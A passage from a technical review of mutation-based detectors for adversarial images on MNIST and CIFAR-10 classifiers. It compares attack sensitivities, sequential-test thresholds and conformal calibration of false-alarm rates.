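| Model | CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 2.20 | 14.06 | 28.65 | 19.77 | 10.36 |
| Model | CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 7.28 | 36.19 | 56.02 | 41.22 | 27.57 |

(The black-box figures for CIFAR-10 deserve less trust than the rest, since the attacker's substitute model was less than 50% accurate.)

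Every attack's average is above the normal average in every row, which makes sensitivity attractive as a score. The relative gap is widest for the smallest mutations. On MNIST, the attack averages are 37 to 80 times the normal average at step size 1, but only about three or four times at step size 10.

Input mutation had a much larger effect on CIFAR-10. At step size 1, the average label change rate was 69.3% for JSMA, 62.0% for FGSM and 54.1% for C&W. Even normal images changed label up to about 24% of the time.

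### The order of the attacks reverses

On MNIST, C&W examples are the most sensitive of the four kinds to input mutation and the least sensitive to model mutation. Their average sensitivity to input mutation at step size 1 is 10.4%, compared with 4.9% for FGSM examples. For model mutation at a rate of 0.01, it is 12.1%, compared with 47.6% for FGSM. The 99% confidence intervals are far from overlapping in either case, so chance in the selection of images can't explain the reversal.

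C&W's rank also changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, its average under model mutation is higher than FGSM's (19.8% against 14.1%). Its average under input mutation there is the lowest of the three given above, although its interval slightly overlaps FGSM's.

Calling an attack's examples sensitive or insensitive therefore makes little sense without saying to what. Each attack has a sensitivity profile, meaning the typical sensitivity of its examples across mutation types, mutation sizes and datasets. A designer can't infer the rest of the profile from one measured entry.

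The type of model mutation also matters. Besides inverting neurons, Wang and colleagues tried replacing weights with random values, shuffling a neuron's weights, and switching neurons within a layer. On MNIST, at a rate of 0.01, random weights change the labels of 56.4% of JSMA examples and 47.9% of FGSM examples on average. Switching neurons reverses the order, with 36.0% for JSMA and 44.7% for FGSM. Among the attacks on MNIST, C&W has the lowest share of changed labels under all four mutation types. On CIFAR-10, switching neurons at a rate of 0.005 changes fewer than 1% of labels in every group, too few to be of much use.

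*MuFF* (2025), a paper on mutation tools, reports a larger difference between mutation types. Twenty mutants of one model disagreed on 0.28% of predictions when the tool added random noise to weights and on 99.97% when it inverted neurons. The rule that a mutant must keep 90% of its accuracy would probably exclude most mutants made by inverting neurons.

The reversal on MNIST comes from comparing two papers, whose classifiers and attack settings may have differed along with the type of mutation. A later comparison avoids most of this problem. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) uses the classifiers from the December paper and tests the label change rate beside its own measurement of how much the outputs of a network's neurons change when random noise is added to the image. It trains a small network to turn those changes into a score.

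On CIFAR-10, the label change rate detected JSMA best of the five attacks, with an AUROC of 0.97, and FGSM worst, with 0.86. The neuron measurement instead detected JSMA worst. With FGSM as the training attack, its AUROC was at least 0.99 on FGSM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool but only 0.89 on JSMA. Training on JSMA raised that to 0.94, still the lowest of the five. Pu and colleagues suggest that noise spread over the whole image is poorly suited to detecting an attack that changes a few pixels a lot. That may be true of their measurement, but it can't be a general rule about input mutation, because JSMA examples were more sensitive than FGSM examples in the May paper.

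An attack's examples can even be less sensitive than normal inputs. Pu and colleagues also studied backdoor attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model outputs a chosen label whenever a certain pattern appears, in this case a white square of 5 by 5 pixels. Under weak noise, the neurons' outputs changed less for images with the square than for clean images, probably because the model gave the chosen label very high confidence. Under noise strong enough to destroy the picture, the outputs changed more for images with the square. A detector that flags high sensitivity scores would therefore rank these images correctly only under the strong noise.

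Different attacks' examples also differ in ways other than sensitivity. In *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples*, Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues (2021) computed 176 statistics from the values entering one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained a second network to name the attack behind each image. After they merged the attacks that were hardest to tell apart, this network was right 93.5% of the time. It distinguished PGD from C&W almost perfectly.

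Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021) give a counter-example in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*. They measured how far each layer's values move when an altered image replaces its original. On CIFAR-10, the pattern across layers was similar for FGSM and PGD at several strengths, with peaks at layers 4 and 7. However, FGSM and PGD are closely related, and the measurement needs the original image, which a detector doesn't have. Sterneck and colleagues use the measurement to decide which layer to attach a detector to.

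### A threshold halfway to the known attack

Suppose that a designer plans to use model mutation on MNIST at a rate of 0.01 and has only FGSM examples. Normal images average 1.28% and FGSM examples 47.56%. A natural choice is to put the threshold halfway between them:

(1.28 + 47.56) / 2 = 24.42%

JSMA examples have an average sensitivity of 50.80% and black-box examples 44.94%, both well above the threshold. C&W examples average 12.07%, which is more than nine times the normal average but still low enough to pass as normal. As in the earlier ten-input example, basing the threshold on FGSM made it too high.

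C&W would have been a better attack for setting the threshold here, because a threshold halfway to its average is 6.7%, which is below the average of every other attack. But the same calculation for other measurements shows that C&W isn't always the better choice.

| Measurement | Known attack | Halfway threshold | Attacks with an average below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation, MNIST, rate 0.01 | FGSM | 24.4% | C&W |
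| Model mutation, MNIST, rate 0.01 | C&W | 6.7% | None |
| Model mutation, CIFAR-10, rate 0.003 | FGSM | 8.1% | None |
| Model mutation, CIFAR-10, rate 0.003 | JSMA | 15.4% | FGSM, black-box |
| Model mutation, CIFAR-10, rate 0.003 | C&W | 11.0% | Black-box |
| Input mutation, MNIST, step size 1 | FGSM | 2.5% | None |
| Input mutation, MNIST, step size 1 | C&W | 5.3% | FGSM |

The safest attack to tune on is the one with the lowest sensitivity, but the designer can't know whether a future attack will have an even lower sensitivity.

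### What the averages hide

Some examples can be above the threshold even when the average is below it. The confidence intervals in the December paper allow a rough estimate of the spread. The half-width of a 99% interval is normally 2.58 times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of images. For FGSM on MNIST, the half-width is 3.56 points with 1,000 images, which gives a standard deviation of about 44 points around an average of 48%. Sensitivity must be between 0% and 100%, so a spread that wide requires many examples near each end.

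These figures imply that the halfway threshold misses at least 28% of FGSM examples, even though it was set using FGSM. If s is an example's sensitivity as a fraction, the average of s(1 − s) is the average of s, minus the square of that average, minus the variance, or 0.4756 − 0.2262 − 0.1910 = 0.058. Examples above the threshold have s of at least 0.244, so their s(1 − s) is at least 0.244 × (1 − s). The average of 1 − s over all examples is 0.524. If a share p of the examples lies below the threshold, they contribute at most p to that average, so the rest contribute at least 0.524 − p. Therefore 0.058 ≥ 0.244 × (0.524 − p), and p is at least 0.28.

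By the same method, C&W examples have a standard deviation of about 13 points around their average of 12%, so some of them probably exceed the 24.4% threshold and would be caught. Normal images have a standard deviation of only about 3 points, so fewer than 2% of them can be above the threshold, and there was probably room to lower it.

AUROC accounts for the whole spread because it compares examples in pairs. Wang and colleagues give AUROC values for both kinds of mutation in the December paper. The model-mutation rows below are for inverted neurons.

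| What mutates | Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | C&W | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | MNIST | 0.977 | 0.995 | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| Model | MNIST | 0.974 | 0.997 | 0.958 | 0.979 |
| Input | CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.925 |
| Model | CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.973 | 0.926 | 0.874 |

The order also reverses on CIFAR-10, where input mutation detects FGSM and black-box examples better than JSMA and C&W examples, and model mutation does the opposite.

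On MNIST, however, C&W has the lowest AUROC under both kinds of mutation. This is hard to reconcile with the May paper, where C&W examples had the highest average sensitivity to input mutation. One possible reason is that a few very sensitive examples raised that average. If two C&W examples in ten had a sensitivity of 50% and the other eight had 0.1%, the average would be about 10%, but many normal images would score as high as those eight. Another possible reason is that the AUROC values come from a different run with other settings. The reversal on MNIST is therefore well supported for average sensitivity, but not for how easily a detector can separate the attacks from normal images.

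The MNIST figures also show that attacks with very different average sensitivities can have similar AUROCs. Under model mutation, C&W examples average a quarter to a half of the sensitivity of FGSM examples, depending on the mutation rate, but their AUROC is only 0.016 lower. Normal images score so low that most C&W examples still rank above them, so a low enough threshold should catch many of the C&W examples that the halfway threshold misses.

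### Why the examples are sensitive at all

The two papers explain sensitivity in different ways. In May, Wang and colleagues proposed that the inputs a model gets wrong are rare, even near an adversarial example, and form small pockets surrounded by inputs the model gets right. A random step from inside a pocket will probably leave it and change the label, while a random step from a normal input will seldom enter one.

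In December, they relied instead on the examples' closeness to the decision boundary, as described earlier. A mutation shifts the boundary slightly, and a nearby example may end up on the other side.

Measurements in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) help explain why normal inputs keep their labels after such shifts. The paper compares a logistic regression, a support vector machine (another simple classifier) and a neural network, all trained on MNIST. For most model pairs and directions, a test image was further from the decision boundary than the two models' boundaries were from each other. A mutated copy of a network should differ from the original less than two separately trained models differ from each other.

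Closeness to the boundary needs a more careful definition, though, because natural images are also close to a boundary, as Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) point out in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. They ran a gradient-based attack on ImageNet photographs and counted the steps it took to change the label. Natural images and ordinary adversarial images both needed very few steps, so the count could not separate them. Random noise did separate them, because it disturbed the model's output much more on the adversarial images.

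The difference is in how many directions lead to the boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the boundary around a natural image as close in a few directions and further away in most. An attack finds one of the close directions, which a random change almost never does. The paper also reports an earlier finding that most FGSM examples do not withstand random distortions. Sensitivity therefore depends on the distance to the boundary in typical random directions, which brings the December explanation close to the May one, at least for input mutation.

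### Whether the explanations predict the reversal

Both explanations account for the gap between adversarial and normal inputs, but they are much worse at explaining how the attacks rank in sensitivity. If only closeness to the boundary mattered, C&W examples should be among the most sensitive to either kind of mutation, because the version of C&W in the December paper doesn't reward pushing an image further once it has crossed the boundary. The May averages on MNIST fit this prediction, but under model mutation on MNIST, C&W examples are the least sensitive.

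DeepFool makes the difficulty worse because it also stops just past the boundary, but its examples have an average sensitivity of 37.6% in the same test, three times that of C&W. On CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.003, DeepFool has the highest average of any attack (30.8%), as closeness to the boundary would predict, but C&W still ranks below JSMA, which doesn't search for the smallest change.

The pocket explanation doesn't fit all the results either. An attack that makes the smallest possible change should leave its example at the edge of a pocket, where a random step easily leads out. That would explain why C&W examples are the most sensitive to input mutation on MNIST, but JSMA examples are clearly more sensitive on CIFAR-10.

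*GGT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) draws a related conclusion about which examples model mutation will miss. The mutated models are accurate, so their boundaries stay very close to the original's, and an example far beyond the boundary should keep its label in nearly all of them. The paper proposes comparing the original with heavily pruned networks instead, because their boundaries differ more. In its re-run of the December detector with at most 100 mutated models per input, accuracy averaged 74.7% on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on SVHN, so the detector's performance also depends on the dataset and network.

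Their argument could explain the low sensitivity of the C&W examples on MNIST if those examples were far past the boundary. The attack seems to have run differently from the original, since it succeeded on 743 of 1,000 attempts, while Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image. But the lower success rate alone doesn't show that the successful examples went further past the boundary. Measuring how far the wrong label's logit leads in each example would show whether they did.

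A further explanation is possible, though it is an inference and not a finding of either paper. A label changes when a mutation removes the wrong label's lead, so sensitivity depends on the size of the lead and also on how far the mutation moves it. The second quantity can differ between images and between kinds of mutation. Suppose that a C&W image has a lead of 1 and an FGSM image a lead of 6:

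| Invented example | Lead | Typical shift from altering pixels | Typical shift from inverting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W image | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| FGSM image | 6 | 3 | 15 |

Altering pixels often changes the C&W image's label but seldom changes the FGSM image's. Inverting neurons often changes the FGSM image's label but seldom the C&W image's, even though each image has the same lead as before.

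FGSM's large shift on MNIST may be partly due to its step size. The group used ε = 0.35 there, which covers the black background with a strong grain that no clean digit has. This grain could push many neurons to unusual values, so that inverting a few of them would badly disturb the output. CIFAR-10 photographs already contain texture, and a step of 0.03 adds little to it, which would fit FGSM's lower rank on that dataset. Step size can't be the full explanation, because DeepFool leaves no such grain and its examples are still far more sensitive than C&W's on MNIST.

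### Images that the model gets wrong unaided

Both papers also measured ordinary images that the model misclassifies and found that these are sensitive too. On MNIST, they average 3.7% under input mutation at step size 1, compared with 0.13% for correctly labelled images. Under model mutation at a rate of 0.01, they average 14.6%, compared with 1.28%. On CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.003, they average 18.0%, which is between the averages for FGSM and C&W.

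Nobody has altered these images, so sensitivity is not specific to tampering. It seems to indicate errors, or at least labels that are close to changing. Wang and colleagues conclude in the May paper that misclassified images and adversarial examples are statistically alike. Whether flagging a misclassified image is a success or a false alarm depends on which inputs count as normal.

That choice also affects the normal level that the designer measures. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the December paper gets about 9.5% of unaltered test images wrong. If they count as normal, the average sensitivity of normal images at a rate of 0.003 becomes

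0.905 × 2.20 + 0.095 × 17.95 = 3.7%

instead of 2.2%. A designer who collects ordinary inputs without checking their labels will get a figure like the higher one, and most of the increase comes from a small group of images whose scores resemble those of an attack.

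## Comparing an input with the normal level

A threshold based on examples of a known attack depends on which attack the designer had. In May 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed setting the threshold without attack examples, by checking only whether an input is more sensitive than normal inputs. Their December detector applies the same idea to mutated models.

### The argument for using normal inputs

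Their argument has four premises:

1. Examples from different attacks differ in average sensitivity.
2. The designer therefore can't predict how sensitive a new attack's examples will be.
3. The average sensitivity of normal inputs is fairly stable for a given model, and the designer can estimate it.
4. Adversarial examples are significantly more sensitive than normal inputs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a detector should compare each input with the normal average, not with any attack's average. A new attack's examples then don't have to resemble an old attack's to be detected, as long as they lie above the normal level. The researchers claim only that such a detector may still catch a new attack.

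The sensitivity tables support the first two premises well. The third holds only while the model, the dataset and the mutation setting stay the same. In the December paper, the normal average on MNIST triples as the share of inverted neurons goes from 0.01 to 0.05, and switching neurons instead of inverting them cuts it by about three quarters. For input mutation at step size 1, the May paper uses a normal level of 0.17% on MNIST and 24.18% on CIFAR-10, about 140 times as high. The argument still holds because the designer can measure the level again after any change, but a level measured on one model can't be used for another.

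The normal level also depends on which images are used to measure it. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating it from training data, but the CIFAR-10 classifier in the December paper labels 99.7% of its training images correctly and only 90.5% of test images. Training images are therefore probably less sensitive than new ones, which would make a level measured on them too low.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Wang and colleagues treat it as known, but their evidence is a handful of published attacks and some misclassified images. Applying it to a new attack means extrapolating from known attacks, which the first two premises are reasons not to do. This extrapolation is smaller than the one required for the halfway threshold, because it concerns only the direction of the difference, not its size.

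Adversarial examples may be sensitive because they lie near the decision boundary. If so, an attacker can avoid this sensitivity by making larger changes, and Chen and colleagues expect model mutation to miss such examples. The backdoor images with a white square, described earlier, were less sensitive than clean images under weak noise. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for attacks that stop near the boundary, but not for attacks in general.

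### The sequential test

A detector estimates an input's sensitivity by trying mutations and counting how often the label changes. Trying a fixed number of mutations wastes computation on clear cases, so both papers use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough.

No test can reliably decide whether a sensitivity is above or below a threshold t if it lies almost exactly at t. The sequential test therefore compares two values on either side:

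p_low = t − δ and p_high = t + δ

The gap between them is the indifference region. As Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, explain, a value inside it is close enough to the threshold that the tester doesn't mind which answer comes out. If z of the first n mutations have changed the label, the test computes

R = p_highᶻ (1 − p_high)ⁿ⁻ᶻ / ( p_lowᶻ (1 − p_low)ⁿ⁻ᶻ )

The numerator is the probability of these results if the input's sensitivity is p_high, and the denominator is their probability if it is p_low. An R of 10 means the results are ten times as probable at p_high as at p_low.

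The designer also chooses two error bounds. Here α is the acceptable chance of flagging an input whose sensitivity is p_low or less, and β is the acceptable chance of passing one whose sensitivity is p_high or more. For model mutation, the procedure is:

1. Set n and z to 0.
2. Take a random mutated model from those accurate enough to keep, and add 1 to n.
3. Run the input through it. If the label differs from the original model's, add 1 to z.
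4. Compute R.
5. If R is at least (1 − β)/α, flag the input. If R is at most β/(1 − α), pass it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Both papers set α and β to 0.05, which puts the two limits at 19 and 1/19. The December paper uses 1/R instead of R and swaps the limits, but the decisions are the same because the error bounds are equal. As printed, both algorithms compute R only after a label change, so an input whose label never changed would never pass. Yet the May results include normal images that passed with an average of zero label changes, so at least the May program must have worked differently from the printed algorithm.

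The limit of 19 keeps the probability of the first error, a flag at p_low, to at most 1/19, or 5.3%. This is because every series of results that ends in a flag is at least 19 times as probable at p_high as at p_low, and the total probability of a flag at p_high can't exceed 1.

That is slightly more than the intended 5%. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that Wald's limits are approximate because they assume R lands exactly on a limit, when it usually jumps past. The two error rates still can't add up to more than α + β, which is 10% here. Limits of 20 and 1/20 would guarantee 5% for each but would require about 2% more mutations. In practice, the error rates are often lower than intended. In an example from Legay and Delahaye, the intended rates were 20% and 10%, and 10,000 simulated runs produced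 17.5% and 8.2%.

### An FGSM example and a C&W example

For example, in the December paper's MNIST setting with 5% of the neurons inverted, normal images average 3.88%, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.53 percentage points. Wang and colleagues use the upper end of that interval, 4.41%, as the threshold and a tenth of it as δ. This makes p_low 3.969% and p_high 4.851%.

Taking logarithms simplifies the arithmetic by turning R into a running total. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) presents the test in this form. The total starts at 0. Each label change adds ln(4.851/3.969) = 0.2007, and each unchanged label subtracts 0.0092. The test flags the input if the total reaches ln 19 = 2.944 and passes it if the total falls to −2.944.

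One label change therefore outweighs about 22 unchanged labels. If the label changes for about one in 23 mutants (mutated models), or 4.4% of the time, the total tends neither to rise nor to fall. That rate is almost exactly the threshold.

Wald also showed how to predict the length of the test. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out, the average number of observations times the average step equals the average total at the end. FGSM examples have an average sensitivity of 54.54%, so for an example at that level the average step is

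0.5454 × 0.2007 − 0.4546 × 0.0092 = 0.105

and the test needs about 2.944 / 0.105 = 28 mutants. For a C&W example at the group's average of 27.73%, the average step is 0.049 and the test needs about 60. The true averages are one or two mutants higher, because the last label change usually carries the total past the limit. The same method gives the other rows below, except that an input exactly at the threshold has almost no drift and its figure comes from the size of the random fluctuations.

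| Input | Sensitivity | Average mutants needed | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM example at the group's average | 54.54% | 28 | Flag |
| C&W example at the group's average | 27.73% | 60 | Flag |
| Any input exactly at the threshold | 4.41% | About 4,700 | Either |
| Any input at p_low | 3.97% | About 3,000 | Pass |
| Input whose label never changes | 0% | 320 | Pass |

C&W examples are only half as sensitive as FGSM examples here, so the test takes longer to detect them, but it does detect both. In the earlier example, which used a lower mutation rate, the halfway threshold missed the typical C&W example.

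The table also shows why a sequential test is attractive. A test with a fixed number of mutants and the same error bounds would need roughly 5,800 mutants for every input, even clear ones. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test when the true value is p_low or p_high, but the sequential test can be slow between those values. The December experiments had 500 mutants per setting, so an input near the threshold would often use all of them without a decision, and the designer needs a separate rule for such inputs.

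The figures of 28 and 60 apply to examples at their group's average. Individual examples vary widely, and those near the threshold need far more mutants. For MNIST mutants made by inverting neurons, Wang and colleagues report an average of 74.1 mutants across five attacks and misclassified images. The averages of these six groups alone would predict about 37, but the examples near the threshold make the higher figure believable.

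### What the error bounds cover

Wang and colleagues write in the May paper that the 5% settings give 95% confidence in a decision, and their algorithm reports an error bound with each input it calls adversarial. The bounds limit how often the test is wrong about whether an input's sensitivity exceeds the threshold, but not how often a flagged input turns out to be normal.

Suppose that a badly written but unaltered 4 changes its label in 10% of mutants. The test in the worked case will almost always flag this image, and it will almost always pass an attack image with a sensitivity of 1%. Both results correctly reflect the images' sensitivity, but the first is a false alarm and the second is a missed attack.

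The 4.41% figure is an upper estimate for the average of normal MNIST images, not for individual ones. The width of the confidence interval implies that individual images have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, so a fair number must lie above 4.41%. On CIFAR-10, with a mutation rate of 0.005, the standard deviation is about 11 points around an average of 5.05%.

Measuring more normal images therefore raises the false-positive rate, because it narrows the confidence interval and so lowers the threshold. With 100,000 images instead of 1,000, the MNIST threshold would be about 3.9%. Wang and colleagues say that smaller values of α and β improve accuracy but require more mutations. That improvement is limited, because even if the test measured every input's sensitivity exactly, it would still flag every normal image above the threshold. To control the false-positive rate, a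 designer has to consider the spread of normal scores as well as their average.

### What the input-mutation detector caught

In the May paper, the threshold is the upper estimate of the normal average times a multiplier μ greater than 1. The table gives the percentage of each group that the detector flagged at the lowest and highest μ tried on each dataset.

| Dataset | μ | JSMA | C&W | FGSM | Black-box | Misclassified | Normal |
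|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 | 95 | 97 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 3.6 |
| MNIST | 2 | 91 | 95 | 62 | 64 | 54 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 77 | 57 | 71 | 74 | 89 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.04 | 75 | 56 | 71 | 68 | 88 | 1.8 |

The detector's threshold was set without examples from any attack, and on MNIST the detector still caught most examples of all four attacks with few false alarms. But detection varied a good deal by attack. C&W was the easiest attack to detect on MNIST and the hardest on CIFAR-10, where the detector missed 43% of C&W examples.

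A high average sensitivity did not prevent these misses. FGSM examples on MNIST have an average sensitivity more than 20 times the threshold of about 0.2%, yet at least 19% of them escaped detection. The average for C&W examples on CIFAR-10 is more than twice the threshold. The fourth premise of the argument is true of both groups on average but probably false for many individual examples.

Raising the multiplier μ from 1.2 to 2 on MNIST lowered detection of FGSM by 19 percentage points and of C&W by only two, while the false-positive rate fell by 1.6 points. Many FGSM examples must therefore have been close to the threshold, at least as this program measured sensitivity. A designer who chose μ by looking at C&W results would think the higher setting barely reduced detection. Choosing μ this way can therefore bring back the dependence on known attacks that the method was meant to remove.

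### Mutation counts that do not fit the parameters

The average mutation counts reported with the detection rates don't agree with the stated parameters. Wang and colleagues set δ to (μ − 1) times the normal level, which puts p_low exactly at that level. With μ = 1.2 on MNIST, p_low is 0.17% and p_high is 0.238%, so each label change multiplies R by 1.4. R is at most 14.8 after eight changes and 20.7 after nine. The test therefore needs at least nine label changes to reach 19, but the paper reports an average of 3.6 mutations for JSMA.

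The same calculation for passing an input gives an even larger gap:

| Setting | Fewest label changes that can flag | Reported average, JSMA | Unchanged labels needed to pass | Reported average mutations, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, μ = 1.2 | 9 | 3.6 | 4,322 | 132 |
| MNIST, μ = 2 | 3 | 1.9 | 864 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, μ = 1.01 | 149 | 25.6 | 461 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, μ = 1.04 | 39 | 13.5 | 114 | 24 |

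An average can't be lower than the smallest possible value. Including missed examples with no label changes in the JSMA averages wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because the detector flagged 95% of JSMA examples in the first row, so the average would still have to be at least 8.5. The experiment also limited each image to 2,000 mutations. At μ = 1.2 on MNIST, no normal image could have passed within that limit under the stated parameters, because even an image whose label never changed would need 4,322 mutations.

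The stated normal level for CIFAR-10, about 24%, also looks wrong. In the detection experiment at μ = 1.01, normal images changed label in an average of 2.3 out of 48 mutations, or about 5%.

Either some of the printed numbers are wrong, or the program stopped on much less evidence than the formula requires. The detection rates may still be a correct count of what the program flagged, but they aren't evidence of how a test with 5% error bounds would perform. Someone who rebuilds the detector from the paper shouldn't expect to reproduce them.

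### What the model-mutation detector caught

Wang and colleagues report average results for the December detector with each of its four mutation types. In the table, "Detected" is the average percentage of inputs flagged across the attacks and misclassified images, excluding the black-box attack on CIFAR-10. "Mutants" is the average number of mutants the test needed on those groups. The threshold is the upper estimate of the normal average, with no multiplier.

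| Mutation | MNIST: detected | False positives | Mutants | CIFAR-10: detected | False positives | Mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted neurons | 96.4 | 10.3 | 74 | 90.6 | 26.0 | 86 |
| Random weights | 94.9 | 9.2 | 76 | 85.5 | 20.7 | 122 |
| Shuffled weights | 91.4 | 7.1 | 105 | 74.8 | 18.4 | 176 |
| Switched neurons | 83.9 | 5.3 | 145 | 56.6 | 15.4 | 303 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector wrongly flags between 15% and 26% of normal images, even though both error bounds are 5%. The classifier labels all of these images correctly. Most of the excess presumably comes from normal images whose sensitivity really is above the threshold.

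Wang and colleagues recommend inverted neurons and random weights because they detect more adversarial inputs. But on both datasets, the four types rank in the same order for false positives as for detection, so part of these two types' advantage comes from flagging more inputs of every kind. The AUROC values are more mixed. For example, inverted neurons, random weights and shuffled weights all score 0.97 for JSMA on CIFAR-10. Switching neurons is worse than inverting them against every attack on CIFAR-10, so the evidence against switching is solid.

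The December paper also multiplies the threshold by ρ, which ranges from 1 to 2 on MNIST and from 1 to 3 on CIFAR-10. A higher ρ lowers both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and Wang and colleagues advise a small ρ where safety matters most. A higher ρ also slows the test, whereas a higher μ made the May detector faster because it widened the indifference region, which made the two values easier to tell apart. In the December paper, the region's width stays the same while the threshold rises, so each label change counts for less. In the worked case, doubling the threshold to 8.82% raises the average number of mutants from 28 to 59 for the FGSM example and from 60 to 142 for the C&W example.

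### What the test costs

Most of the computing time goes into making the mutants. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues needed 6.2 seconds on average to produce one accurate mutant by inverting neurons, and on CIFAR-10 they needed 16.1 seconds. Running an image through a mutant takes less than a millisecond. If c_g is the time to make a mutant, c_f the time to run one and n the number of mutants per input, then checking m inputs with a stored set of mutants takes

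m · n · c_f + n · c_g

Making a set of 69 mutants for MNIST takes about seven minutes and is done once. Each input then takes about 0.05 seconds to check. Wang and colleagues say the detector can judge an input within 0.1 seconds using stored mutants.

That figure probably doesn't describe ordinary use, where most inputs are normal. In the worked case, even an input whose label never changes needs 320 mutants before it passes, which takes about 0.22 seconds at the same speed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that normal inputs need more mutants, because the test compares them with a threshold close to their level. Running mutants in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

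Limiting the number of mutants saves time but reduces detection. Chen and colleagues considered 500 mutants too many for real applications, so they set a limit of 100 in their re-run, where the test used 51 on average on CIFAR-10 and 77 on SVHN. The limit may explain part of the low accuracy they found. With the December paper's CIFAR-10 figures at the same mutation rate of 0.007, an input needs at least 22 label changes to be flagged at the hundredth mutant, so the test would miss many examples with a sensitivity below about 22%, even though the threshold is only 8.4%. It also could not classify any input as normal, because that takes at least 161 mutants. Chen and colleagues used a different classifier, so the exact numbers would differ, but a low limit always reduces detection most for the attacks whose examples are least sensitive.

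## Setting the threshold to a false-alarm limit

The mutation detectors set their threshold at an upper estimate of the average score on normal inputs, but false alarms come from the normal inputs that score highest. A designer who wants to limit false alarms to 5%, for example, has to set the threshold from those highest scores.

### The average and the upper tail

Suppose that 20 normal images have the following sensitivities, in per cent:

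0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 18, 25

The scores of the 20 images average 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The half-width of a 99% confidence interval for the average is 2.58 × 6.6 / √20, or 3.8 points, so the threshold is 7.8%. Three of the 20 images score above it, a false-positive rate of 15%. With 2,000 images in the same proportions, the half-width would be about 0.4 points and the threshold 4.4%. Five in every 20 images would score above that, so the false-positive rate would be 25%.

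With enough data, the false-positive rate approaches the share of normal inputs that score above the average for normal inputs. That share depends on the shape of the distribution. It is 25% here and would be about 50% if the scores were symmetrical around their average. Multiplying the threshold by some factor, as Wang and colleagues do, lowers the rate, but the designer can't tell by how much without looking at the highest scores.

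### Setting the threshold by rank

Let α be the highest false-positive rate that the designer will accept. (In the sequential test, α was the chance of misjudging a single input's sensitivity, which is a different limit.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n normal inputs that had no part in training the model or designing the score. These are the calibration set.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
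3. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th score as the threshold, and flag any new input that scores higher.

For the 20 images above and a limit of 10%, k is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, rounded up to 19. The 19th score is 18%, so the detector flags anything above that. For a limit of 5%, k is 20 and the threshold is the highest score, 25%.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give this rule as a way to detect outliers. It belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to give a model's outputs a guaranteed error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the same rule through a p-value. When high scores are the suspicious ones, it is

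p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the input's) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags the input if p is at most α. In the example, one calibration score is at least as high as 20%, so an image with a sensitivity of 20% has p = 2/21, or 9.5%. The detector flags it at a limit of 10% but not at 5%, as the rank rule does.

### Why the guarantee holds

The detector is guaranteed to flag a new normal input with probability at most α if the new input and the n calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. This condition holds when all the inputs are drawn independently from one unchanging source, but it generally fails when normal inputs change after calibration.

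The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that no two scores are equal, and rank the new input's score together with the n calibration scores, from lowest to highest. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The detector flags it only if it is higher than at least k calibration scores, which means a rank of k + 1 or more. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so

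P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the probability is also above α − 1/(n + 1), and the rule is hardly stricter than it has to be when n is large. Ties can only reduce false alarms, because an input that equals the threshold passes. This matters for sensitivity, where many normal inputs share a score of 0.

The argument holds for any score and any distribution of scores, provided the designer fixes the score before looking at the calibration scores and computes it the same way for every input. Training images are unsuitable for calibration because they probably score lower than new ones. A mutation detector could use the share of label changes over a fixed set of 500 mutants as its score. If the designer kept the sequential test to save time, the test's own errors could push the false-positive rate above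 the limit.

### How many calibration inputs are enough

With 200 calibration inputs and a limit of 5%, k is ⌈201 × 0.95⌉ = 191. The threshold is the 191st-lowest score, and the average false-positive rate is 10/201, or 4.98%. This average is taken over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. As Bates and colleagues point out, the guarantee may be too weak for someone who has only one calibration set.

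They also give the distribution of the true rate from one calibration set to another, a result due to Vladimir Vovk. Let ℓ be (n + 1)α rounded down. If the scores are continuous and the inputs independent, the true rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, which has

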